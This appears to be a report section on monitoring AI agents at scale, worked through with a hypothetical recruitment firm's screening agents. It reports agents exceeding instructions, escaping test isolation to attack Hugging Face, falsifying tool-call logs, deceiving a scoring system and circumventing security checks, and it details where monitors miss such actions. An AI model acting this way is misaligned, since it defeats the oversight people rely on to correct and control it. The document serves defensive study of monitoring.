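The monitor raises an alarm only if both stages flag an action, so their rates multiply. Suppose the first check, which is cheaper to run, flags 98% of harmful and 10% of harmless actions, and the second confirms 97% of the harmful and 5% of the harmless actions it receives. The combined recall is 0.98 × 0.97, or 95%, and the combined false positive rate is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. The firm would have 960 false alarms a day instead of 1,920. The first check can be oversensitive because its false positives only trigger the second check.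 But if it passes a harmful action, the second check never receives it. The second check can also miss harmful actions. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Code, a second stage cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

A widely quoted saving comes from Anthropic's classifiers, which check chatbot conversations for dangerous content such as help with making weapons. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that two-stage checking reduced the classifiers' computing overhead from 23% to about 1%. Anthropic's own publications confirm this, with Sharma and colleagues giving 23.7% for the original system and *Next generation constitutional classifiers* giving roughly 1% for its successor if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in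 *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put the successor's overhead at 3.5% of the earlier system's, which is about 0.8% if the earlier figure is 23.7%.

Two-stage checking was only part of the reason, however. Cunningham and colleagues first built a more accurate single check that cost 50% more than the original system. They then put a smaller model in front of a larger one, which received about 10% of the traffic, and costs fell by a factor of 5.4. But updating the larger model and making it more efficient accounted for a factor of three, so the two stages contributed less than a factor of two. Costs fell another eightfold, mainly because they replaced the small model with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the chatbot's model already produces as it writes. The probe sent on about 5.5% of the traffic.

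The recruitment firm probably could not use such a probe, because the probe needs access to the model's internals, which deployers rarely have. The 1% figure also does not hold for all agent monitoring. *Exstill* cites OpenAI as saying that monitoring all tool use by customers of its Astra model involves significant computing costs.

How much the false alarm rate improved also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports that the new system wrongly refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of traffic, 87% less than the original. The 87% is relative to the 0.38% in the first paper, but Cunningham and colleagues list 0.073% for their own version of the earlier system. Against that figure, the reduction would be about a third. At a rate of 0.05%, the recruitment firm would still get only 96 false alarms a day. A monitor for rejections may have a much higher rate, because telling unfair rejections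 from fair ones is much harder than telling chemical weapon instructions from chemistry homework.

### Keeping the traces

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that recording every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractically expensive. They describe a bank that uses agents to verify new clients' identities and look up their credit histories. Several companies hold the data from this work and do not share it, so the bank might not be able to assemble a complete trace even if it paid for one.

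The recruitment firm could probably afford the storage. If each consequential action involved six steps and each step took up 100 kilobytes, six months of traces would occupy about 15 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Having an AI model read all the traces would cost far more than storing them.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording less detail and concentrating on high-stakes uses. They cite network security, where companies may record only one data packet in 1,000. At that rate, the recruitment firm would keep the traces of 192 actions a day and have about a 2% chance of recording at least one of the day's 19 harmful actions. A sample can reveal a common problem, such as a large difference in rejection rates, but it will usually miss a rare one.

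Full traces also create a privacy risk, because they contain applicants' CVs and perhaps explanations of an illness or a divorce. Live monitoring can work without storing any of this. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter that deletes harmful text messages without keeping a record of the conversation. But they note that delayed harms may require an organisation to keep logs long after an agent has stopped running, perhaps for longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum.

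Kaptein and colleagues suggest storing the record in two parts. The monitor's scores and decisions would be widely available for audits, while the content of each step would be open only to people investigating an incident. An auditor could check how often the monitor had held a rejection without needing access to any CVs, but anyone investigating the Brazilian diploma would still need to read the applicant's file.

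## What automated monitors have caught and missed in use

The false-alarm calculation for the recruitment firm used assumed error rates. AI companies have published some measured rates, mostly for coding agents and agents in tests, and the company that built the monitor often did the measuring itself. The EU's high-risk duties will usually not cover these uses, even after December 2027. The results are still useful to the firm because they include misses, false alarms and cases where an alarm came in time but nobody stopped the agents.

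### Claude Code's monitor

Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code, which replaces permission requests, is probably the best documented monitor in everyday use. Anthropic has published its miss rate on four sets of harmful actions:

| Harmful actions | Number | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases of employees' agents exceeding their instructions | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
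| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | not stated | 12%, later 7% |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", and it is the only one of the four that comes from real work. But it amounts to about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. The 52 cases are also not a random sample. Anthropic took them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, so the set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. If monitors tend to overlook the same actions as people, the true miss rate is higher.

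In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had authorised. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not authorised it to overwrite the project's history. The monitor mainly tests whether the user authorised the action. This would not help much in recruitment, where the firm authorises its agents to reject people, so an unfair rejection would pass as easily as a fair one. The four miss rates do not measure how often a monitor would catch unfair rejections.

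The false positive rate of 0.4% rests on more data, because Anthropic measured it on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work. That rate is low for a single call, but the chance of a wrong block grows over a session. At Gusto, a company that uses the monitor, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the monitor is useful, but false alarms could account for most of those sessions, because at a 0.4% rate a session with only 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of a wrong block.

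The monitor has stopped some serious mistakes. When Claude failed to upload a report to an internal Anthropic drive, the monitor blocked it from publishing the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another session, the monitor blocked deletions Claude had queued that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. But a company can list the actions its monitor blocked far more easily than the ones it missed.

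In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the testers and the monitor both stopped 137 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The monitor alone stopped another 800, and the testers alone stopped six. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from the monitor's 89.0% to 89.6%. The other 110 commands would still have gone through, though full-time reviewers might have stopped more of them.

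### Tests by outside companies

Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. It gave Anthropic the attacks that got past Anthropic's monitor, and Anthropic improved the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks the old version would have missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version would have caught. A deployer would therefore be wise to retest a monitor after every update, even one meant to improve it. The final miss rate was 7%, but Anthropic cautions that this applies to attacks designed to defeat the monitor, not to real traffic.

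A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions planted in web pages and other material could make an agent do something harmful. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the monitor on. But with the monitor off, the average success rate was only 0.09%, so the models provided nearly all the protection.

The results for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, show the effect of monitoring more clearly. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access, and 5.83% when a second model reviewed its actions. Anthropic commissioned this comparison with its competitor, and OpenAI has since released a new version of the review mode.

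A stress test of Claude Code's monitor produced much worse results. The monitor missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's instructions and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones, according to besthub.dev's summary, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The test used 128 scenarios that varied in, among other things, how much a mistake could affect and how risky the environment was. Another Claude model judged the 253 resulting actions, with some human verification.

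In the published counts, the monitor stopped 27 of the 142 actions that exceeded the instructions and missed 115. It examined 64 of the missed actions and let them through. A more accurate model would not have caught the other 51, because Claude Code allows some kinds of action, such as edits to project files, without sending them to the monitor.

The 81% is compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because the scenarios deliberately tested unclear or risky situations while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. A second-hand summary is also weak evidence for a precise rate. But with miss rates between 5.7% and 81% for the same product, a vendor's recall figure is of little use to the recruitment firm unless the vendor also describes the test cases. For a screening agent, those cases would have to include unfair rejections.

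### Monitoring inside Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind monitors Google's internal agents much as a firm might guard against a rogue employee. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) lists three measures of how well this works: recall, coverage (the share of activity the monitor examines) and time to response (how quickly a person or system acts on a finding).

Recall alone can be misleading if coverage is low. In the Claude Code stress test, 64% of the harmful actions reached the monitor and it stopped 30% of those, so it stopped only 19% of all harmful actions.

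Shah and Flynn report that a prototype has reviewed a million coding-agent tasks after the fact and passed its findings to people. Their article gives no figures for coverage, recall or response time, so it shows that review on this scale is possible but not how accurate it is. They say most flagged events came from agents misunderstanding a task or being too eager to complete it, not from agents working against their operators. Google also used the results to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent, so problems such as accidental data deletion can be addressed as they emerge.

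OpenAI found that its monitoring was too narrow when it tried out a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Many safety controls judge each action separately, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In one task, the model published its results on a public code site despite instructions to post them only to an internal channel. In another, it got around a security check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable.

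OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that examines the whole trace and can pause the session and alert the user. It then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low-severity.

These results are hard to assess because OpenAI gives no rates for catches, misses or false alarms. One missed command would have ended every process the agent had permission to end on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out, so the low severity may partly reflect luck. OpenAI also reports observing no serious circumvention in the weeks after it restored access. This is encouraging, but OpenAI could have observed none because the monitor missed it.

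### The alarms around the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the same day it found evidence that agents in its own tests had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could exploit security flaws, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, or about nine a minute for more than five days. Roughly 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

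OpenAI was not without monitoring. Its technical report on the incident describes three alarms:

- On 27 June, a security tool detected scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test and found that they were using a software server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the server had failed, a second alarm led staff to discover that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July.
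- On 19 July, six days after the attack had ended, the security tool flagged unusual account activity. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day and linked them to Hugging Face on the next.

The failure had more than one cause. OpenAI had focused the monitors that read agents' written reasoning on internal coding, so research tests like these largely went without them. The security tool did work, and it raised its first alarm two weeks before the attack, but staff investigated and let the test continue. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp the importance of the message board in early July, although another internal team had seen an agent using one in late May.

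Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Even after the third alarm, which staff acted on the same day, about five and a half hours passed before OpenAI began stopping the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and took full control of a machine outside their test environment. A monitor that only alerts people may be too slow for agents that work this fast.

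The decision on 27 June resembles the one that Article 26(5) will require of deployers, although OpenAI was testing its own models rather than deploying a high-risk system. If the recruitment firm's monitor raised a comparable alarm about its screening agents, the firm might have to suspend them instead of recording the cause and carrying on.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company detected and analysed the attack "largely with AI of our own". Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* reports that software for spotting unusual activity flagged the attack. AI agents then reviewed more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions within hours, a job that would otherwise have taken days. Commercial AI models had blocked the analysis because their safety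 controls treated the attack data as potentially harmful, so Hugging Face ran an openly available model on its own infrastructure. A deployer that uses a commercial model as a monitor should check that the model will process the material it has to judge.

### Whether better monitors would have prevented it

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also says that, in preliminary experiments, the reviewing model in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI assessed the systems itself, after it knew what had happened. METR did not check the claims because its inquiry excluded OpenAI's plans for preventing a repeat.

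An extra day's warning would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and two weeks' warning had not been enough in June. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most serious alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It is also working on software that would end a test if nobody responds.

METR's investigation shows how much work it can take to find out afterwards what agents did. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of individual agent runs. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI and had to delegate much of the analysis to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents". Some relevant activity was also missing from the data, so METR's counts are approximate, though they are more independent than most published figures on monitoring. METR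 took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication.

METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records, but METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm it. The safest course for a deployer is to record tool calls where the agent cannot change them. The recruitment firm, for instance, could compare the agent's trace with the mail server's list of rejections sent.

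### Monitors that rely on written reasoning

OpenAI found that the agents were often highly explicit in their written reasoning about trying to deceive the automated scoring system. A monitor reading that reasoning could have noticed the attempted deception before the resulting actions looked suspicious. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

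In September 2026, OpenAI said that the written reasoning of its newer model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. Shah and Flynn expect that models may learn to hide their reasoning or do more of it without visible text. Developers would then have to analyse the models' behaviour and perhaps inspect their inner workings.

Claude Code's monitor is less exposed to this problem because it ignores the agent's explanations. For the same reason, it can miss a harmful plan if each action looks harmless, so Anthropic regards monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary. Neither would be enough for the recruitment firm, because an agent that marks applicants down for employment gaps may never mention the gaps in its reasoning, and each rejection may look reasonable.

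### Delays of weeks and of hours

Two other incidents in 2026 lasted or went unnoticed for very different lengths of time. In March, an internal agent at Meta exposed data for two hours. On 18 June, an agent opened non-public files of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, and OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later.

These intervals do not show whether a monitor was missing, raised an alarm that staff ignored, or wrongly judged the action to be safe. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff had investigated two alarms before the attack began, yet OpenAI discovered the link more than a week after the first access to Hugging Face's systems. The delay was therefore not simply due to a lack of monitoring, and adding another monitor would not have fixed the decision to let the test continue.

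Even the shortest of these delays would be serious for a firm with many agents. In two hours, the recruitment firm's 200 copies take 48,000 consequential actions, including 19,200 rejections. If a fault went unnoticed for eight working days, they would take about 1.5 million such actions. The firm also could not count on the people affected to report a fault, because a rejected applicant sees only one email. Hugging Face had its own monitoring and could see thousands of the attackers' actions.

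## Semi-automated monitoring and the division of work

OpenAI's security tool raised its first alarm two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and staff let the test continue. An alarm helps only if somebody has settled beforehand what happens next. In semi-automated monitoring, software checks all activity and people decide the cases it passes to them. A deployer that sets up such an arrangement has to make four decisions:

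- what the software checks;
- what it may stop on its own;
- what it escalates to a person;
- what people sample afterwards from the actions it let through.

A poor choice on one point can undermine the others. If the monitor checks everything but isn't allowed to block anything, a harmful email has usually gone out by the time someone reads the alert. If people see only the cases the monitor escalates, they never learn what it misses. The EU's AI Act does not prescribe how to divide the work, and its high-risk duties will not apply to recruitment until December 2027, so the existing proposals for dividing it are advisory.

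### Matching the controls to the action

The Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025, is mainly useful for deciding what to stop and what to escalate. The Partnership is a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. It uses "real-time failure detection" to mean software that tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or escalates to a person. The software therefore monitors in real time, but a person may become involved only after an alarm.

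How strong the controls should be depends on the stakes, the reversibility of failures and the agent's affordances. The stakes are high if an agent handles sensitive personal data or works in a regulated high-risk field, and low if it schedules meetings. Reversibility is how easily someone can correct a failure. The Partnership on AI counts payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do. An agent that chooses and combines its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in subtler ways than one with a fixed set of tools.

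All the recruitment firm's screening is high-stakes, but a ranking is easier to reverse than a rejection email. What the agent is able to do (its affordances) depends on how the vendor built it. A copy that may look up an applicant on the web halfway through a task needs closer checking than one that always follows the same steps.

Because no single control catches everything, the Partnership recommends layers of controls that operate before an action, during execution and across several steps. For a rejection, these could be a rule that checks the recipient, an AI model that assesses the stated reason while the email waits to be sent, and a running count of rejections by group. The Partnership concedes that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a poorly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people or miss critical failures. A firm can use the three factors to decide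 where it needs its strongest controls, but not to work out how many alarms a day it should be prepared to handle.

Srikumar and Nguyen propose monitoring tiers for whole deployments. A company would heavily monitor an agent that runs compliance checks on loan applications and lightly monitor one that summarises meeting notes. If the recruitment firm also uses agents to take notes, it could monitor those less closely. But all 200 screening copies belong in the top tier, so these tiers don't reduce the work of monitoring them. Srikumar also contributed to the Partnership's report, so the two proposals are not independent support for each other.

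### Holding one action while the others continue

Stopping an agent at every alarm wastes much of its working time. With the error rates assumed earlier, each copy triggers an alarm about every 50 minutes. If it then waited 30 minutes for a reviewer, the firm would lose more than a third of its output, even though the monitor had flagged only 1% of actions. Nannini and colleagues warn that such a bottleneck gives organisations an incentive to reduce the scope of oversight.

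Their solution is software that tracks which planned actions depend on the results of others. It suspends only the actions that depend directly on the held one and lets the others run. Once a person has decided, the software re-evaluates each suspended action before carrying it out, because circumstances may have changed.

Suppose the monitor holds the rejection of the applicant with the Brazilian engineering diploma. The agent can go on to the next applicant, whose CV has nothing to do with hers, but the shortlist has to wait because she may belong on it. If another candidate withdraws in the meantime, the software must rebuild the shortlist from current data.

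This works less well in recruitment than in invoice processing, because applicants compete for the same places. If a recruiter fills all the interview slots while the engineer's case waits, overturning her rejection won't get her an interview, even though no data passed from her case to the others. The firm would have to treat the interview slots as dependent on every open case, or give reviewers a deadline.

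Nannini and colleagues also want software to set the level of oversight for each action just before it happens. In their example, a credit score close to the approval threshold needs more oversight than one far from it, because an error is more likely to change the outcome. The same applies in recruitment to the applicant ranked eleventh when recruiters open only ten files. According to Nannini and colleagues, existing software for enforcing rules on running agents does not do this adequately, so a deployer could not have bought it off the shelf in April 2026.

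### Checkpoints and graded alarms in Singapore's framework

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives more practical advice on what to escalate. It says that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes "impractical at scale", and that organisations should instead define checkpoints where a person must approve. These checkpoints cover high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as sending communications, and unusual behaviour, such as a delivery agent picking a route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own checkpoints, for example for purchases above a certain amount.

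IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and clear, without long logs or raw data. It also suggests that people sometimes edit an agent's plan instead of just accepting or refusing it. A reviewer at the recruitment firm could correct the entry "no relevant degree" and send the engineer's application back for ranking. If she could only block the email, the wrong entry would stay in the file.

Under IMDA's scheme, a low-priority alarm waits for a scheduled review, while a high-priority one may halt the agent until a person has assessed it. A catastrophic malfunction may require staff to terminate the agent and switch to a fallback. IMDA also recommends a gradual rollout. The recruitment firm could start with 20 copies and count the alarms for a few weeks before deciding how many reviewers 200 copies would need.

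The framework collects current practice from government agencies and companies, so it is good evidence of what organisations consider workable but weaker evidence that the measures prevent harm. It refers to the Partnership's report for further cases that call for human involvement. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that the framework's May revision drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and added case studies involving PwC, Tencent, Google and Workday.

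### A scheme for the 200 screening agents

The recruitment firm could combine these proposals as follows.

| Decision | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| What the software checks | All 192,000 consequential actions a day, one by one and in totals across all copies |
| What it may stop on its own | Any flagged action, and all 200 copies if alarms exceed a limit |
| What goes to a person | Every flagged action, and the list of rejections for each vacancy |
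| What people sample afterwards | 300 randomly chosen rejections a day that the monitor did not flag |

Rankings take effect immediately unless the monitor flags them. Rejections go into an outbox, and a reviewer releases each vacancy's list the next morning. By then, colleagues have decided the flagged cases, and the software has compared rejection rates between groups. Requests for missing documents go out after an automatic check, because the agent needs the reply to continue.

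If nobody answers an alarm about a rejection, the email stays in the outbox. A shortage of reviewers then delays the firm, but the applicant can still get the job as long as the vacancy stays open. Low rankings need a separate precaution. Recruiters should not be able to open a list until someone has ruled on its flagged rankings.

The firm needs an outbox, a control that pauses every copy, and detailed logs, and it cannot build any of them without the vendor. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* points out that the Act gives deployers no framework for specifying what they need from interacting agents before they buy, and that deployers have no standard way to check it afterwards. IMDA suggests settling security and performance in the contract. It advises deployers to find another product if one lacks necessary controls, or to use the agent for less, for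 instance by restricting its access to sensitive data.

Staes-Polet's talk *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (2025) presented a draft report by The Future Society that spreads governance measures across model developers, system providers and deployers. The talk places particular responsibility on model developers, because they have the most resources and expertise. To identify risks, for example, they would map broad pathways to harm, while a deployer might only fill in a form. That could be enough before the agents start work, but the recruitment firm cannot set its alarm limit by filling in a form, because the limit depends on its vacancies, applicants and staff.

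The final report, *Ahead of the Curve* (2025), argues that the new ways agents cause harm may justify updating the Act's list of high-risk uses, according to Nugteren. This could extend the duties to agents they currently leave out, possibly including coding agents.

### How many people the scheme needs

Staffing depends mostly on how long a reviewer spends on each alarm. With the monitor's assumed 95% recall and 1% false positive rate, the firm gets 1,938 alarms a day, of which 18 are real. The table assumes eight-hour days without breaks.

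| Task | Cases a day | Time per case | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alarms after a quick look | 1,938 | 45 seconds | 3 |
| Deciding alarms after a full review | 1,938 | 10 minutes | 40 |
| Releasing lists of rejections | 256 | 20 minutes | 11 |
| Reviewing the random sample | 300 | 10 minutes | 6 |

The whole scheme needs about 20 people if the reviews are quick looks and about 57 if they are full reviews. If reviewers spent a quarter of their time on breaks and training, the 57 would rise to 76. That is still far fewer than the 320 people needed to spend two minutes on every rejection, because software selects the individual cases that get a close look.

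A reviewer can see in forty-five seconds that an email has the wrong recipient. Checking whether a Brazilian engineering diploma meets the requirements of a job in Munich takes longer, because the reviewer has to read the CV, look up the qualification, find the failed search in the trace and write down a reason.

The firm might try to save money by giving every alarm a quick look and only the doubtful cases a full review. If reviewers sent 20% of false alarms and 80% of real ones to full review, there would be about 400 full reviews a day, and the work would take 11 people instead of 40. But they would dismiss about four of the 18 real alarms after a quick look. If they did as badly as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, they would dismiss about 16.

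A more accurate monitor saves labour without this loss. If the false positive rate fell to 0.1% and recall stayed the same, there would be 210 alarms a day, and four or five people could spend ten minutes on each. The firm should therefore compare the price of a better monitor with the salaries of about 35 reviewers, and may well find that the better monitor costs less overall.

Alarm overload is already a problem in cybersecurity. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, that they routinely miss critical signals, and that 71% experience burnout. The recruitment firm's 40 reviewers would each see 48 alarms a day, which seems manageable, but if there were only three reviewers, each would see 646.

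### What reviewers need in order to judge a case

More time doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the relevant knowledge. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example of a bank that uses agents to check new clients, a reviewer has to decide whether an agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory. That requires expertise in client checks as well as skill at sorting alarms. The recruitment firm could send alarms about foreign degrees to people who know those qualifications, and alarms about employment gaps to people trained in discrimination law. These specialists cost more, and the firm would need enough of them to cover holidays and busy days.

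IMDA's advice to keep requests short can conflict with this. A summary that reads "no relevant degree found, reject?" is easy to read but leaves out the fact that matters, which is that the search failed. A better request would state the decision in one line, then give the evidence against it and link to the full trace.

However, the trace may be incomplete. The Partnership on AI reports in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that the software frameworks companies use to build agents don't consistently generate the records needed to monitor those agents. If the log contains only the word "rejected", even an excellent reviewer has to screen the applicant again.

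Finding the cause of a failure is harder still. Nugteren cites a 2025 study of multi-agent systems by Zhang and colleagues, in which the best AI methods identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failure logs and marked 15–30% of cases as uncertain. Someone reviewing a rejection only has to decide whether the applicant is qualified, which may take ten minutes. The firm should have a separate team investigate causes, because a reviewer who also has to explain each fault will soon have a long queue.

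Poorly supported reviewers can be blamed for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, who calls such a reviewer a "liability sponge". They recommend recording what notice the reviewer received, what she decided and why, and what happened next. This record would also show whether she had 45 seconds or ten minutes to decide.

### Thresholds that follow the budget

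Srikumar and Nguyen argue that engineering budgets, not risk, currently determine what companies monitor. They compare this to a hospital that decides which patients to monitor based on the price of the sensors.

A firm can also save money less visibly by raising the monitor's alarm threshold. If the recruitment firm had budgeted for only ten reviewers, they could fully review 480 alarms a day. An engineer could raise the threshold until the monitor produced exactly that many. The backlog would disappear, every alarm would get a full ten-minute review, and the monthly report would look good. But recall might drop from 95% to 60%, letting about eight harmful actions a day past the monitor instead of one.

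The firm could make this harder by setting the budget only after deciding how many misses it will tolerate. It could also require someone outside the department that pays the reviewers to approve any change to the threshold, and log the change with its expected effect on recall. If the reviewers still couldn't keep up, the firm would have to run fewer copies. These rules would probably be unpopular during a busy hiring season, when the firm would be most tempted to raise the threshold.

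### When to pause all 200 copies

One alarm may concern only one applicant, but a sudden rise in alarms often means that something is wrong with the system. The firm normally gets about 40 alarms every ten minutes. If alarms were independent, it would almost never get 80 in ten minutes by chance, so it could have the software pause every copy at that number. But alarms may cluster when a vacancy attracts unusual applicants, so the firm would have to adjust the limit after a trial period.

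Suppose a faulty update causes the monitor to flag one action in 20. Flags reach the limit of 80 in four minutes, after 1,600 consequential actions. About 640 of these are rejections, all still in the outbox. The firm has to rerun the rankings made since the update, but no applicant has received a wrongful rejection.

A weaker fault could stay below that limit. If the share of flagged actions rose from 1% to 1.5%, there would be only about 60 alarms every ten minutes, but the daily total would rise from 1,938 to about 2,900. A second limit of 2,200 a day would catch this in the afternoon, before anyone released that day's rejections.

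Limits on differences between groups need more care, because frequent checks produce false pauses. The agents process about 200 applicants with employment gaps every nine minutes. If the software compared that group's rejection rate with other applicants' every nine minutes, and paused everything whenever the difference exceeded twice the typical chance variation, even perfectly fair agents would trigger two or three pauses a day. Each half-hour pause would delay 12,000 consequential actions, and staff would soon want to switch the limit off.

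The firm could instead wait for 800 applicants from each group and require a difference of four times the chance variation. A false pause would then occur about once every four or five years, and the firm would still usually detect a real difference of ten percentage points in little more than an hour. By then, the outbox might contain 1,100 rejections of people with employment gaps, so the firm has good reason to hold rejections overnight instead of for an hour.

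After a pause, the copies should stay stopped until a named person restarts them and records why. At OpenAI, the test continued unless staff stopped it. A firm that reverses this default can still make the same mistake, but only if someone decides to restart the copies. The pause also gives staff time to work out whether the firm must notify the authorities and suspend the system under Article 26(5).

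### Why people need to review a random sample

Reviewers can't tell from alarms alone how much harm the monitor misses. If they confirm 18 alarms a day, the monitor might have caught 18 of 19 harmful actions or 18 of 1,000. To find out, they have to check a random sample of the actions it let through. If they picked cases that looked odd, they would probably miss the same ordinary-looking errors as the monitor.

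Suppose seven of the day's 18 real alarms concern rejections. Reviewers also examine 300 of the roughly 76,000 rejections that the monitor did not flag, and find that three are wrong. The estimates are then

missed rejections = 3 ÷ 300 × 76,000 = 760 a day,

recall for rejections = 7 ÷ (7 + 760) = about 1%.

The vendor's promised recall of 95% was evidently measured on other kinds of harm. With only three cases, the true number of misses could be anywhere between about 160 and 2,200 a day. Even at 160, the monitor would miss more than 19 in 20 wrongful rejections.

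A random sample can contain no errors even when there are many errors overall. If reviewers find nothing wrong in n randomly chosen cases, the firm can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3 ÷ n. After one day and 300 cases, that limit still allows up to 760 wrongful rejections a day. After 20 working days and 6,000 cases, it allows up to 38 a day. Random samples are therefore mainly useful for finding common faults that the monitor does not recognise, such as a systematic misreading of foreign degrees.

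To check for bias, the firm should sample some groups more heavily. If one rejected applicant in ten has an employment gap, a simple random sample of 300 contains about 30 of them. Suppose reviewers disagree with 15% of rejections of people with gaps and 5% of the others. With 30 people in the smaller group, the 10-point difference is about one and a half times the typical chance variation. If the firm instead draws 150 people at random from each group, the difference is almost three times the typical chance variation. When estimating total misses, the firm has to give reviews of people with gaps less weight, because the sample contains a larger share of them than the full set of rejections does.

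Reviewers should judge each case without knowing what the agent decided. The firm could mix in applicants who passed the screening and ask reviewers which ones deserve an interview. It should also include applicants the agents ranked so low that no recruiter opened their files. Otherwise, if agents learned to keep unwanted applicants out of the outbox by ranking them last, those applicants would be missing from the sample too.

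### Limiting permissions instead of monitoring

Some people argue that companies should restrict what agents can do instead of watching them. IMDA supports at least part of this, recommending that companies give each agent only the tools and data it needs and limit its freedom to plan its own steps if the task has a standard procedure. Users should also not be able to give an agent permissions they don't have themselves. For example, a junior recruiter who isn't allowed to reject applicants could not authorise an agent to reject them.

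The recruitment firm's agents need to read CVs and write rankings, but not to delete files, change a job's requirements or email anyone except applicants. If the software blocks those actions, reviewers don't have to deal with alarms about them. Nannini and colleagues warn that training can lead an agent to evade oversight even when its instructions forbid it, so the limits have to operate outside the model. For example, a mail server that rejects the agent's login is safer than an instruction not to send emails.

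The "rule of 2" helps a firm decide which permission to remove. According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority uses it to assess agents. Without human oversight, an agent should not combine all three of the following:

- processing input from untrusted sources;
- access to sensitive data;
- autonomous action that affects people.

Meta published a version of the rule in October 2025, building on work by the software developer Simon Willison. The rule is mainly a defence against planted instructions, which could make an agent reveal other applicants' details.

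A screening agent has all three properties. It has to read strangers' CVs and access applicants' files to do its job, so the firm can only restrict its actions. The outbox does this by letting agents draft rejections but allowing only a person to release them. Permission limits and human review complement each other here, since the limit creates the point at which a person decides.

Srikumar and Nguyen respond to the argument for limits by saying that relying on constraints alone assumes a company can predict failures, and that monitoring exists for the ones it can't. This is persuasive for errors of judgement, since an agent that wrongly ranks the Brazilian engineer last uses only permissions it must have. But their response overstates what monitoring can do, because people also have to decide in advance what most monitors look for. The random sample is the part of the scheme that depends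 least on predicting failures.

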